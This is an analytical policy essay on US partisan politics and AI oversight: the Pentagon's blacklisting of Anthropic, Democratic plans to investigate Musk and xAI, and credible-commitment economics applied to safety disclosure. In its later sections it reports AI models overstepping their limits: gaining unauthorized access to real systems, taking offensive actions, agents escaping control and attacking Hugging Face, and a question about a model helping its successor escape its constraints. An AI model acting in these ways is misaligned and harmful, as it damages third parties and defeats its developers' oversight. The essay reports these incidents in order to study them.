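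Republicans would probably see an exclusion of Grok as partisan, even if the reason for it were sound. If a Democratic administration removed Grok from federal agencies in 2029 because it still produced abusive images, Musk's supporters would remember what he spent against Democrats, and many would conclude that he was being punished for his politics.

### The new majority's plans

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027. They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), and Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes if every member is present, so House Democrats would need around 30 Republicans to join them. Their most useful independent power is therefore the subpoena. The top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee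 said "Lawyer up" after the election, according to ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here’s what they plan to investigate* (2026).

Musk faces the most scrutiny. Democrats plan to examine his government cost-cutting operation, its access to sensitive data, and whether his companies profited from his influence over the administration. Basu reports that they also want answers about his reported contacts with Vladimir Putin and about an October slowdown of Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, that disrupted Ukrainian drone operations. Lawmakers have already demanded SpaceX's AI safety records.

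Each of these subjects would deserve an investigation under a president of either party. A donor who gains public contracts while advising the president is a standard case for legislative oversight. *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* (Novelly, 2026) cites a left-leaning group's count of at least $10 billion in new SpaceX contracts since Musk left his advisory role. But Democrats have an obvious grievance against Musk, and the number of separate inquiries could punish his companies even if each one is justified.

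A Senate aide came closer to a threat over contracts, telling Novelly that from January the Armed Services Committee was likely to take "a different posture" toward the Pentagon's handling of its SpaceX contracts. The committee might only ask why the military depends so heavily on one supplier, a dependence that also worries people inside the Pentagon.

The incoming committee chairs have also taken an interest in Grok. In October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the top Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, told Trump to preserve the questions he had asked chatbots in his official work and their answers. They wanted to know whether Grok had influenced White House policy, though their letter also covered ChatGPT and Claude. The letter imposes almost no burden on xAI because they asked for the president's records, not the developers'.

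Other plans reach beyond Musk. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions in August and sought sworn testimony from AI chief executives. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. That is a safety question, and its answer matters equally whichever party OpenAI's leaders support. According to *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, Democrats also want to examine whether data centers raise household electricity bills, an inquiry that covers a whole industry.

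The dispute over Nvidia is the most heated of these, although the company's main business is AI chips, not models. Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November after pressure from Trump, while Congress was asking about the company's compliance with export controls. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

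Republicans also objected. Senator John Curtis of Utah asked who in the government had spoken to Nvidia's board, and three House Republicans said in a joint statement that serious national security questions remained. Their involvement makes it much harder to dismiss the inquiry as an attack on a friend of the president.

A congressional committee can embarrass a company and run up its legal bills, but unlike the executive branch, it cannot cancel a contract or exclude a vendor. Its hearings are also mostly public and include the minority party, so a chair who harasses a company for its politics has to do it in front of opponents. Hearings can still do harm, but these limits mean that even a hostile set of them in 2027 would fall short of the equal or wider use of executive power that the third premise predicts.

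Texas Democrats may be the first in their party with both a grievance and the executive power to act on it. They won the governorship and the attorney general's office in November, and the incoming attorney general, Nathan Johnson, has pledged to scrutinize state broadband grants to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. This will be ordinary enforcement if Texas finds a fault in the grants and treats other recipients the same way. If it cancels only Starlink's grants, that will be the first case outside Washington to support the third premise.

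Texas also offers a reason to doubt that AI companies are becoming partisan targets. Musk had accused Senator-elect James Talarico of hating the state, but after winning, Talarico praised Musk as a business leader and offered to work with him. Talarico may want to keep Musk's factories in Texas, which would show how economic interest can discourage revenge.

### Why the president's friends are exposed too

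The political scientist Henry Farrell argued that the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic also concerns companies that support the administration. He made the argument in Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, written before the blacklisting, while the Pentagon was still threatening Anthropic.

Farrell's argument starts from the sociologist Marion Fourcade's work on how governments have come to depend on private companies for data and basic functions. This dependence gives the companies power, so a president who wants full control of the government has a reason to discipline them. Farrell then takes up Alondra Nelson's view that the administration has replaced known procedures with executive discretion rather than deregulating AI. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, made a similar point to NOTUS when he called the result "very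 personalist regulation".

Discretion is dangerous even for those who currently benefit from it. Farrell draws here on Nikhil Kalyanpur, who argues that wealthy supporters of a strong ruler trade the risks of democratic politics for the less predictable risks of losing the ruler's favor. Musk has faced this risk. During a public quarrel with him in June 2025, Trump suggested saving money by ending Musk's government contracts and subsidies. By November 2026, according to Berkowitz, Trump was promising to protect Musk from Democrats. Trump's position changed without any change in the quality of the rockets Musk's company made.

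Farrell adds a scenario of his own, in which a Democratic president in 2029 dictates terms to SpaceX or to Palantir, the data company led by Alex Karp. He recalls a call in which Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, thanked Musk for providing Starlink to Ukraine and pleaded for a few weeks to arrange a contract. Farrell suggests that the conversation might have gone very differently if an earlier administration had already used the Defense Production Act to force a technology company to supply what it wanted. He makes clear that he does not want the act used against Anthropic.

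This warning about incentives is persuasive, but the precedent Farrell had in mind was not set, because Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of forcing it to supply Claude. A Democratic president would mainly inherit a stronger power to exclude companies, which works badly against a company the government can't replace. SpaceX carried out almost 94 percent of American orbital launches in 2025, according to figures Novelly cites, and its competitors are years from offering the military a full alternative. Musk has told the government that he is happy to cancel any contract it does not want.

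Exclusion would work much better against Grok. Several companies sell comparable models, and an agency can switch between them far more easily than the Space Force can find another rocket. A future administration that wanted to hurt Musk without disrupting its own satellite launches would find his AI business the easiest of his companies to punish. Government dependence on an AI company offers that company limited protection anyway, as Anthropic's case showed.

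Farrell's argument seems to give friendly companies a reason to support limits on these powers while their allies hold office. They could also try to keep the other party from ever winning. Musk's midterm spending looks more like the second approach, and after it failed, he has more reason to worry about how a Democratic administration would use such powers.

### A first move in AI

| Act | Who acted | Whom it reached | Did politics supply a reason? |
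|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Commission vote, 2024 | Appointees of California Democrats | SpaceX, through an Air Force plan | Partly, in some commissioners' words |
| "Woke AI" order, 2025 | Trump | Vendors of language models to agencies | Yes, but as a general rule |
| Missouri letters, 2025 | A Republican attorney general | Four companies | Yes, directly |
| xAI investigation, 2026 | A Democratic attorney general | xAI | No evidence of it |
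| Ban on Anthropic, 2026 | Trump | Anthropic | Yes, for at least part of it |
| Draft contract terms, 2026 | Trump administration | Vendors to federal agencies | Partly, through the ban on ideological judgments |
| FTC inquiry, 2026 | A Republican-led agency | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | No clear evidence so far |

The government-wide ban remains the most severe of these acts, and no Democratic act in the table comes close to it. For federal agencies, this is because Democrats did not control them. The finding is weaker for the states, because fifty governments buy AI products and few of their decisions attract national attention. A governor of either party could have dropped a vendor over its owner's politics without attracting notice.

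Some evidence points against escalation. Conservatives also criticized the blacklisting. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI plan before leaving the administration, compared it to "corporate murder", with no obvious partisan reason to do so. Trump's opponents and at least some of his former advisers evidently agree that a government should not treat a supplier this way.

The administration has also continued to deal with Anthropic. After the blacklisting, the White House discussed government use of Mythos with the company, and in September it accepted Anthropic's signature on the safety accord. But the Pentagon did not lift its exclusion. Different parts of the government probably wanted different things, and officials can overlook a grudge when a model is useful enough.

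Republicans have therefore made the first move against an AI developer, but a cycle of partisan punishment has not yet formed. California's treatment of SpaceX shows that some Democratic appointees were capable of something similar before any AI developer was involved. The third premise is unproven, and nothing Democrats have said since the midterms commits them to fulfilling it. The next two years will probably bring hostile hearings and, in Texas, perhaps a test of restraint. If a Democratic administration takes office in 2029, Grok is the most likely target, and the most informative evidence will be whether officials apply the same tests to its competitors before they remove it.

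## What long-term oversight requires of government

Control of the presidency will probably change several times over the decades when advanced AI may need oversight. The fourth premise is that this oversight must stay consistent through those changes. Economists have studied a similar problem, called credible commitment, since the 1970s. A commitment is credible when others believe it because breaking it would be damaging or difficult, even for a later government.

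### Promises that become inconvenient

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can have trouble keeping its word even when it means well. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams to protect houses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can foresee that once the houses exist, the government will want to protect them. So they build on the plain, and the government pays for dams it had planned not to build.

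Economists call this time inconsistency. The best plan today stops being the best plan later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. A government that could bind itself would consider how tomorrow's policy affects what people do today. A government free to choose again tomorrow ignores that effect, because people have already acted. The two governments would choose the same policy only if expectations don't change what people do, or if what people do doesn't affect the result. Other economists have defended fixed rules by arguing that officials are badly informed or want revenue, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*. Kydland and Prescott's argument for fixed rules needs neither assumption.

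The problem is worse when a ruler gains directly from breaking a promise. Seventeenth-century English kings could borrow money and then delay or refuse repayment. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the settlement after the revolution of 1688 let the government commit credibly to respecting property. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 because lenders now expected repayment. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* gives their central point, that a rule has quite different effects when the ruler can readily revise it than when the ruler cannot.

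Scholars disagree about what made the English promises believable. Cox, in *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, contrasts two views. One is that lenders were safe if they could expect the Commons, the Lords or the Crown to block any law that revised the promise. The other emphasizes a governing majority's freedom to do as it prefers. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that adding vetoes can help, but that the result depends on how partisan interests line up. A veto does little to reassure a lender if its holder would also gain from default. An executive order has no such protection, since one person can issue or revoke it.

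Regulators of telephone companies face the same difficulty. A company spends heavily on cables that it cannot dig up and use elsewhere. Once the cables are in the ground, the government can cut the permitted price until it barely covers running costs. The company will keep operating, because some income is better than none, but it will never recover what it spent. Investors who foresee this will not lay the cables. Levy and Spiller's *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994) compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that many regulatory procedures can work as long as something restrains arbitrary action by officials. *The Institutions of Regulation* concludes from their work that the details of pricing and market entry matter mainly once that restraint exists.

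### A duty that takes years to pay off

If the government required AI developers to protect their model weights from foreign intelligence services and test every model for dangerous capabilities, compliance would take years. Developers would have to redesign data centers, vet staff and build testing teams. They would do some of this anyway to keep rivals from stealing their products, but they would pay for the rest only if they expected the rule to last and compliance to protect them, for example by securing permission to release their models.

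A rough calculation shows how these two conditions interact. Suppose compliance costs a developer an extra 3 units at the start and brings a benefit of 1 unit in each presidential term that the rule survives. The first term's benefit is certain. In each later term, the rule has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and once gone, it never returns. The expected benefit is 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 units, which exceeds the cost, so the developer invests.

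If the company also faces a separate 20 percent chance, in each later term, that a government punishes it despite its compliance and permanently ends the benefit, the investment is no longer worthwhile. The chance of keeping the benefit through a term falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the expected benefit falls to about 2.8 terms, which doesn't cover the cost. Either risk alone would have left the investment worthwhile. A real company would be even harder to persuade, because it would also value distant benefits less than near ones.

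The comparison with telephone cables has limits. A testing team can turn to other work within weeks, and letting officials examine a model before release costs a developer fairly little. A government that often changes its mind can still run a voluntary testing program as long as companies see some advantage in it. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for expensive physical security than for testing.

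### Fixed purposes and movable thresholds

Oversight can be consistent even as its technical thresholds change. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a default threshold that the Commerce Department could update. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, models below such a threshold can become as capable as earlier models above it. A government that kept the same threshold for 20 years would miss many dangerous models.

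Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead tells officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This threshold can change as the technology advances, but developers may not know where it is, which would make it hard to plan around. Officials are to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model whose knowledge of biology made it dangerous.

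British telephone regulation in the 1980s and 1990s is a useful model for changing a threshold without breaking a promise. British Telecom could raise its regulated prices each year by no more than inflation minus a set figure. The regulator tightened this cap by raising the figure from 3 percentage points in 1984 to 7.5 in 1993. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in the British telecommunications sector*, interpret such tightening largely as an adjustment to more competition and more favorable costs and demand. The basic commitment survived changes of regulators and officials because British courts uphold contracts and several weak safeguards reinforced one another. But Spiller and Vogelsang thought the commitment would hold only if changes in government were not long-term.

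An AI regime could likewise keep the same purpose and the same procedure for changing thresholds while the thresholds changed. Nobody can know what the threshold will be in 2035, but developers would know that the government wants to prevent the theft of dangerous models and that any new threshold would come with reasons and time to comply.

Long-term oversight requires some trust in the officials who change the rules. Levy and Spiller found that where officials are hard to restrain, a government may need inflexible rules to make a credible commitment. If AI developers come to fear political punishment, they have reason to ask Congress to put exact numbers in a statute, which is the part of an AI law that goes out of date fastest. A loss of trust could therefore make oversight worse even if every developer obeyed the rules.

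### The testing institute since 2024

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up under Biden, remained in place after the revocation. It had signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk.

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that renamed the institute but left its responsibilities largely unchanged. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) concluded that the administration was keeping its commitment to standards but shifting the emphasis from safety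 to secure innovation.

Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials removed Burns after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. If the Post was right, the government's testing body lost a director because of the quarrel with one company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Fall had resigned after three months. The head of the institute's parent agency has filled in since.

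In June, reports emerged that the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its test results. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let it publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd valued its public evaluations of Chinese models, which had exposed security weaknesses that American businesses needed to know about. His objection is more credible because he was criticizing his own party's administration. The halt may not have been complete, since the institute's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16.

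By October the institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) feared that politics would influence the institute's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. The institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

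Yet the testing continued. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month, and the institute had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the administration's priorities. In late October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the institute, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. The institute still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and much of its original purpose has therefore survived a change of governing party, two changes of name and the loss of two directors in four months.

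### How long executive orders last

Much current policy depends on executive orders. Trump issued 292 of them between January 20, 2025 and October 22, 2026, more than Barack Obama or George W. Bush issued in eight years, according to States United's *Executive (Dis)Order* (2026).

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) examines the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts and what shortens its life. Thrower found that an order's lifespan depends on both its fixed characteristics and the changing political climate. Orders tend to be revoked sooner when later presidents disagree with the one who signed them.

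Presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president comes from the other party. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on his first day in office was therefore unusual, although the average includes many uncontroversial orders. Foreign aid rules on abortion are a more discouraging comparison, because presidents reversed them at every change of party from 1993 to 2021.

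Whether an order is formally revoked can also be a poor guide to its practical effect. In 2015 Obama ordered local police to return certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles. Trump revoked the order two years later, but this had no practical effect on what the police received, because departments had already sent the equipment back and the Pentagon had scrapped much of it. By contrast, Obama ordered the prison at Guantánamo Bay closed within a year but never managed to close it.

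Presidents have revoked 21 percent of the executive orders that move, release or assign government property or staff, compared with 30 percent of the others. An AI testing laboratory with trained staff would probably be harder to undo than a request that developers volunteer their models. The June 2026 order mostly sets up such a request. A future president could end it by signing another order, and developers could end it sooner by declining to take part.

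### The government as a contract partner

The blacklisting may also have made the government's contractual commitments less credible. Kat Duffy made this argument soon afterward in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Duffy starts with OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. When asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, the company replied that it could terminate the contract.

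Anthropic had assumed it could walk away too, but the government responded to its refusal by blacklisting it. Duffy concludes that the safety terms in any military AI contract are only as reliable as the government's willingness to respect them. More than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official had told Axios that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price". To Duffy, this sounded like political retaliation rather than a security finding.

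The argument is persuasive that the right to leave is worth little if the government blacklists companies for leaving. But courts offer more protection than the argument implies, because a company can sue over a broken contract, and a judge blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic within a month. The D.C. Circuit has since held, however, that a vendor's refusal of an important term can help justify excluding it. A vendor's lawyer would now have to warn that insisting on a safety limit could contribute to the company's exclusion as well as lose it the sale.

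The Pentagon also faces a commitment problem. Once the military has built systems around a model, the vendor can threaten to withdraw permission to use it and demand better terms. The "any lawful use" clause is a sensible way to prevent this in advance. But the Pentagon pressed Anthropic for the clause within months of signing a two-year agreement, so each side could plausibly accuse the other of being unreliable.

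Developers still deal with the government. Three companies signed testing agreements in May, about ten weeks after the blacklisting. This is some evidence against Duffy's view, but the agreements are voluntary and require fairly little of the companies. Distrust would more likely lead a developer to postpone security upgrades, and those decisions are private.

### Swings without a change of party

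Sceptics can object that neither turnover nor punishment explains most of this instability. Biden's order was revoked 13 months before the government blacklisted Anthropic, and "safety" was removed from the institute's name almost nine months before the blacklisting. Many of the later changes happened under one president.

In May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an AI order the following afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the order stalled after a few last-minute phone calls. (Alan Rozenshtein now works at Anthropic, as Lawfare discloses.) Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2 (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*,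 2026): the government would get up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

Ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing, the administration sent the export letter that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, which the company had released that Tuesday. Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that a phone call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, apparently helped trigger the letter.

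Trump's approach changed again in the fall, as the White House took a more active role. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the voluntary safety accord, and in October he set up Clayton's task force. By early November he had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers, according to ABC News. But the White House had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept the accord.

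The change of administration explains the revocation of Biden's order and probably the new name in 2025. Burns's removal is the only change that punishment of a vendor might explain. The others seem to have come from lobbying, competition between government offices and alarming news about the models. Some may have been reasonable, since a government should respond when it learns something new about a dangerous technology. Developers will find it hard to tell such responses from arbitrary changes unless officials explain their reasons.

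None of this refutes the fourth premise, which concerns what oversight needs rather than what has disrupted it, but it does show that one party could hold the presidency for 20 years without providing consistency. It also affects how much harm punishment can do. In the earlier calculation, if the rule's chance of surviving each term were 60 percent instead of 80, the developer could expect only 2.5 terms of benefit and would refuse to invest even with no risk of punishment. That risk changes the decision only when the rest of policy is fairly stable. American AI policy may not yet be stable enough for the risk to matter much, at least for the most expensive investments.

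### When the settled policy is a bad one

A second objection is that consistency has no value if the policy is wrong. Lutnick made a version of this argument in 2025 when he said, as quoted by MeriTalk, that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". If he was right, keeping Biden's approach for the sake of continuity would only have prolonged a mistake. People who want strict rules could say the same of Trump's approach. A completely credible promise never to license AI models would be a disaster if the models became dangerous enough to need licensing. A government that had bound itself in 2023 would have been stuck with a policy based on what officials understood then.

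The objection is right that voters should be able to choose a government that regulates AI more or less strictly. But it is a much weaker argument against maintaining the government's ability to find out what AI models can do. The research group LawAI defends a related strategy, "radical optionality", which aims to preserve democratic governments' ability to make good decisions about AI that could transform society. Under this strategy, governments would aggressively adopt policies that improve safety without greatly reducing innovation.

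Trained evaluators and a long record of comparable test results fit that description. A president who wants to regulate needs them to know which models to restrict, and one who opposes regulation needs them to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Senator Budd asked for the testing to continue because he thought it helped American companies, but a supporter of strict rules could have made the same request.

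Agreement of this kind is harder to reach on other parts of oversight. Some opponents of regulation will see any government testing as a first step toward licensing. The parties may also never agree on when an official should be able to stop a release. A developer deciding whether to rebuild its data centers needs to know how strict the security rule will be in the coming years, and better testing cannot resolve that uncertainty.

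## How punishment could weaken oversight

Government testers can examine a model, but they cannot see most of what its developer knows about it. How much companies share depends on what they expect officials to do with the information. The fifth premise is that repeated partisan punishment damages the consistency that oversight needs. Companies might disclose less, avoid safety commitments that officials could hold against them, or seek protection from a political party. The public and the courts might also come to distrust enforcement even when it is justified.

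### Why a company might stay silent

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and no law requires the developer to tell the government. Telling the government is worth 3 units to the company, because government scientists can help fix the problem and customers value candor. But the disclosure also creates a lasting record, which a future administration that dislikes the company could use as an excuse to ban it. The company would lose 100 units from a ban.

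Each presidential term has a 50 percent chance of bringing a hostile administration, and a hostile administration has a 4 percent chance of misusing the record. The chance of misuse in any one term is therefore 2 percent and the expected loss is 2, so a company that looks only one term ahead will disclose.

Over three terms, the chance that nobody misuses the record is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94.1 percent. If misuse can happen only once, the expected loss is about 5.9. The company now does not disclose its finding, even though the record would most likely not have harmed it.

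| Terms for which the record can hurt the company | Expected loss with a 4 percent chance of misuse | Expected loss with a 2 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.96 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 2.97 |

At 4 percent, disclosure is no longer worthwhile for the company over two terms, while at 2 percent it is still barely worthwhile over three. These figures are invented, and a real company would care less about losses ten years away. But they show that a small risk of severe punishment can outweigh a moderate benefit if the record can be used against the company for long enough. That worry is realistic because Trump's 2025 order on banks had regulators review decisions that banks had made under earlier administrations.

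Democratic retaliation would give more companies a reason to withhold information. If only Republicans punish developers, a developer with Republican allies has little to fear from either party and can disclose freely. If Democrats also punish them, that developer has the same reason to stay silent as its competitors. Companies already out of favor with Republicans have that reason in both cases.

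The Pentagon used some of Anthropic's candor against it. The government's official record of its reasons includes Dario Amodei's January essay on the dangers of AI. Its lawyers repeatedly cited the trouble that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had with Claude, which emails between Amodei and Emil Michael had described as "almost resolved". Michael's memo described Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits as a demand for "an approval role" in military operations. None of this was a test result showing that Claude was dangerous, which is the information an overseer most needs.

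The export letter of June 2026 is a closer example. It followed a report of bypassed safeguards and led Anthropic to switch off two models. A developer could conclude that it can lose a product within days once a weakness is known. But a security agency acting in good faith might also move that fast, so the episode would discourage disclosure even if no one in government held a grudge.

### Did anyone fall silent?

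In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in a heading that the measures against Anthropic "have chilled speech". Most of the evidence under that heading is about what people feared would happen. Anthropic said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. These commercial reactions are weak evidence about whether anyone withheld a safety concern.

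Meeting the legal test is also easier than showing that the measures actually kept anyone from speaking, which is what an overseer would ask. Anthropic only had to show that they would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and the government did not dispute this.

Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the court that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Four trade groups warned in TechNet's *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026) that federal purchasing could become "contingent on political favor" and that every company now faced "a new and unbounded risk" when deciding whether to work with the government. They had made much the same argument to the D.C. Circuit in April, predicting in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026)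 that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk.

If companies did leave government work, oversight could suffer even if no company held back from speaking, because a developer that sells nothing to the government has less reason to let officials test its models. But the trade groups were mainly concerned with the cost of removing Claude from their members' products, which they said would take some companies at least six months. In their short sections on speech, the groups assert that members have rights they want to use, but they give no example of a member that stayed silent.

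Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was suing, and many of the trade groups' members use Claude in products they sell to the Pentagon. The employees' evidence is harder to dismiss, because some of them worked for competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Irpan (2026) emphasized in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* that the OpenAI and Google employees who filed a brief in March signed it as individuals.

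There was also a great deal of open criticism. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Microsoft filed a brief in its own name. Lawyers from Perkins Coie, one of the law firms Trump had tried to punish, wrote the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (EFF, 2026) for organizations including FIRE, the Cato Institute and EFF, a digital-rights group.

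People who speak out are a poor sample of those who might be afraid to. The signatories of the March brief included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who could easily find another job. A junior engineer at a small defense contractor might have read the same news and decided to say nothing, and that decision wouldn't appear in any court filing. The record supports a finding that the measures could silence people, but it can't show how many people they silenced.

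### The companies that kept disclosing

Anthropic's behavior is the best evidence against the idea that punished companies stop disclosing information. In April, while it was suing the government, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before letting anyone outside the company use it. In July, it revealed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

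In September Anthropic published more about these incidents, including a transcript it had edited to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. The transcript would give strong evidence to an official who wanted to exclude Anthropic. On October 9, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

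OpenAI also disclosed a good deal. In July its agents escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). It disclosed six more cases in September, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By October 16 the company had published 19 cases (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

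It is less clear how voluntary these disclosures were. No American law required them, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two (Fortune, September 2026). OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report about its agents' hijacking of a German wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

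Outsiders made the wiki incident public before OpenAI did. OpenAI then said its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company published its first cases under the new framework soon afterward. It also started a new process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

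The risk of being caught changes the earlier calculation. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that outsiders will discover a finding the company hid, and that the company would lose 20 if they did. Staying silent then carries an average loss of 4. Disclosure avoids that loss and is worth 3 in itself, for a total benefit of 7. This exceeds the expected loss of 5.9 over three terms, so the company now discloses the finding.

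The 2026 disclosures are weaker evidence about whether companies would disclose findings from private tests, because incidents on other people's websites are quite likely to come out anyway. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides some of the missing evidence. It lists 24 cases from public documents, most of which its compilers believe happened during real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and 13 of those concerned a preview version of Mythos that the company announced after the blacklisting. Outsiders would probably have struggled to discover many of these cases. The list also includes two incidents that companies would share only anonymously, perhaps because they feared officials, customers or the press.

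Companies also seem to choose whom they tell about incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, two House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. OpenAI later published many such cases. It may have wanted to avoid giving one party material for a hearing, or its lawyers may have needed more time.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI developers have not generally stopped disclosing safety incidents. Disclosures made after mid-October, when the FTC's demand for documents on such incidents became public, are a stronger test of whether developers will continue. OpenAI described two more cases on October 20, according to ABC News, an early sign that it had not stopped.

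### Commitments that officials can hold against a company

The evidence is stronger that a safety commitment can become a liability. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk from Anthropic increased when it insisted on terms that constrained the department "beyond what is in the law". He also argued that these terms met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. According to Judge Lin's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the government's lawyer suggested at the first hearing that Anthropic had shown subversive tendencies by "questioning" how the military used its technology and "raising concerns" about it.

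Lin rejected this reasoning, but the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon treat a vendor's refusal of a contract term as evidence of risk, so vendors have to plan for either view. Hegseth also praised Anthropic's competitors for never raising such concerns, and a vendor that heard this would learn that it was safer not to raise any.

AI developers who feared punishment would drop their precise commitments first. A suspicious official could describe a promise that a model will never choose human targets as a veto over the military. Developers could avoid that charge by promising only to support responsible use, but an overseer cannot check whether they have kept such a promise. Their public pledges could then sound as serious as before without constraining anyone.

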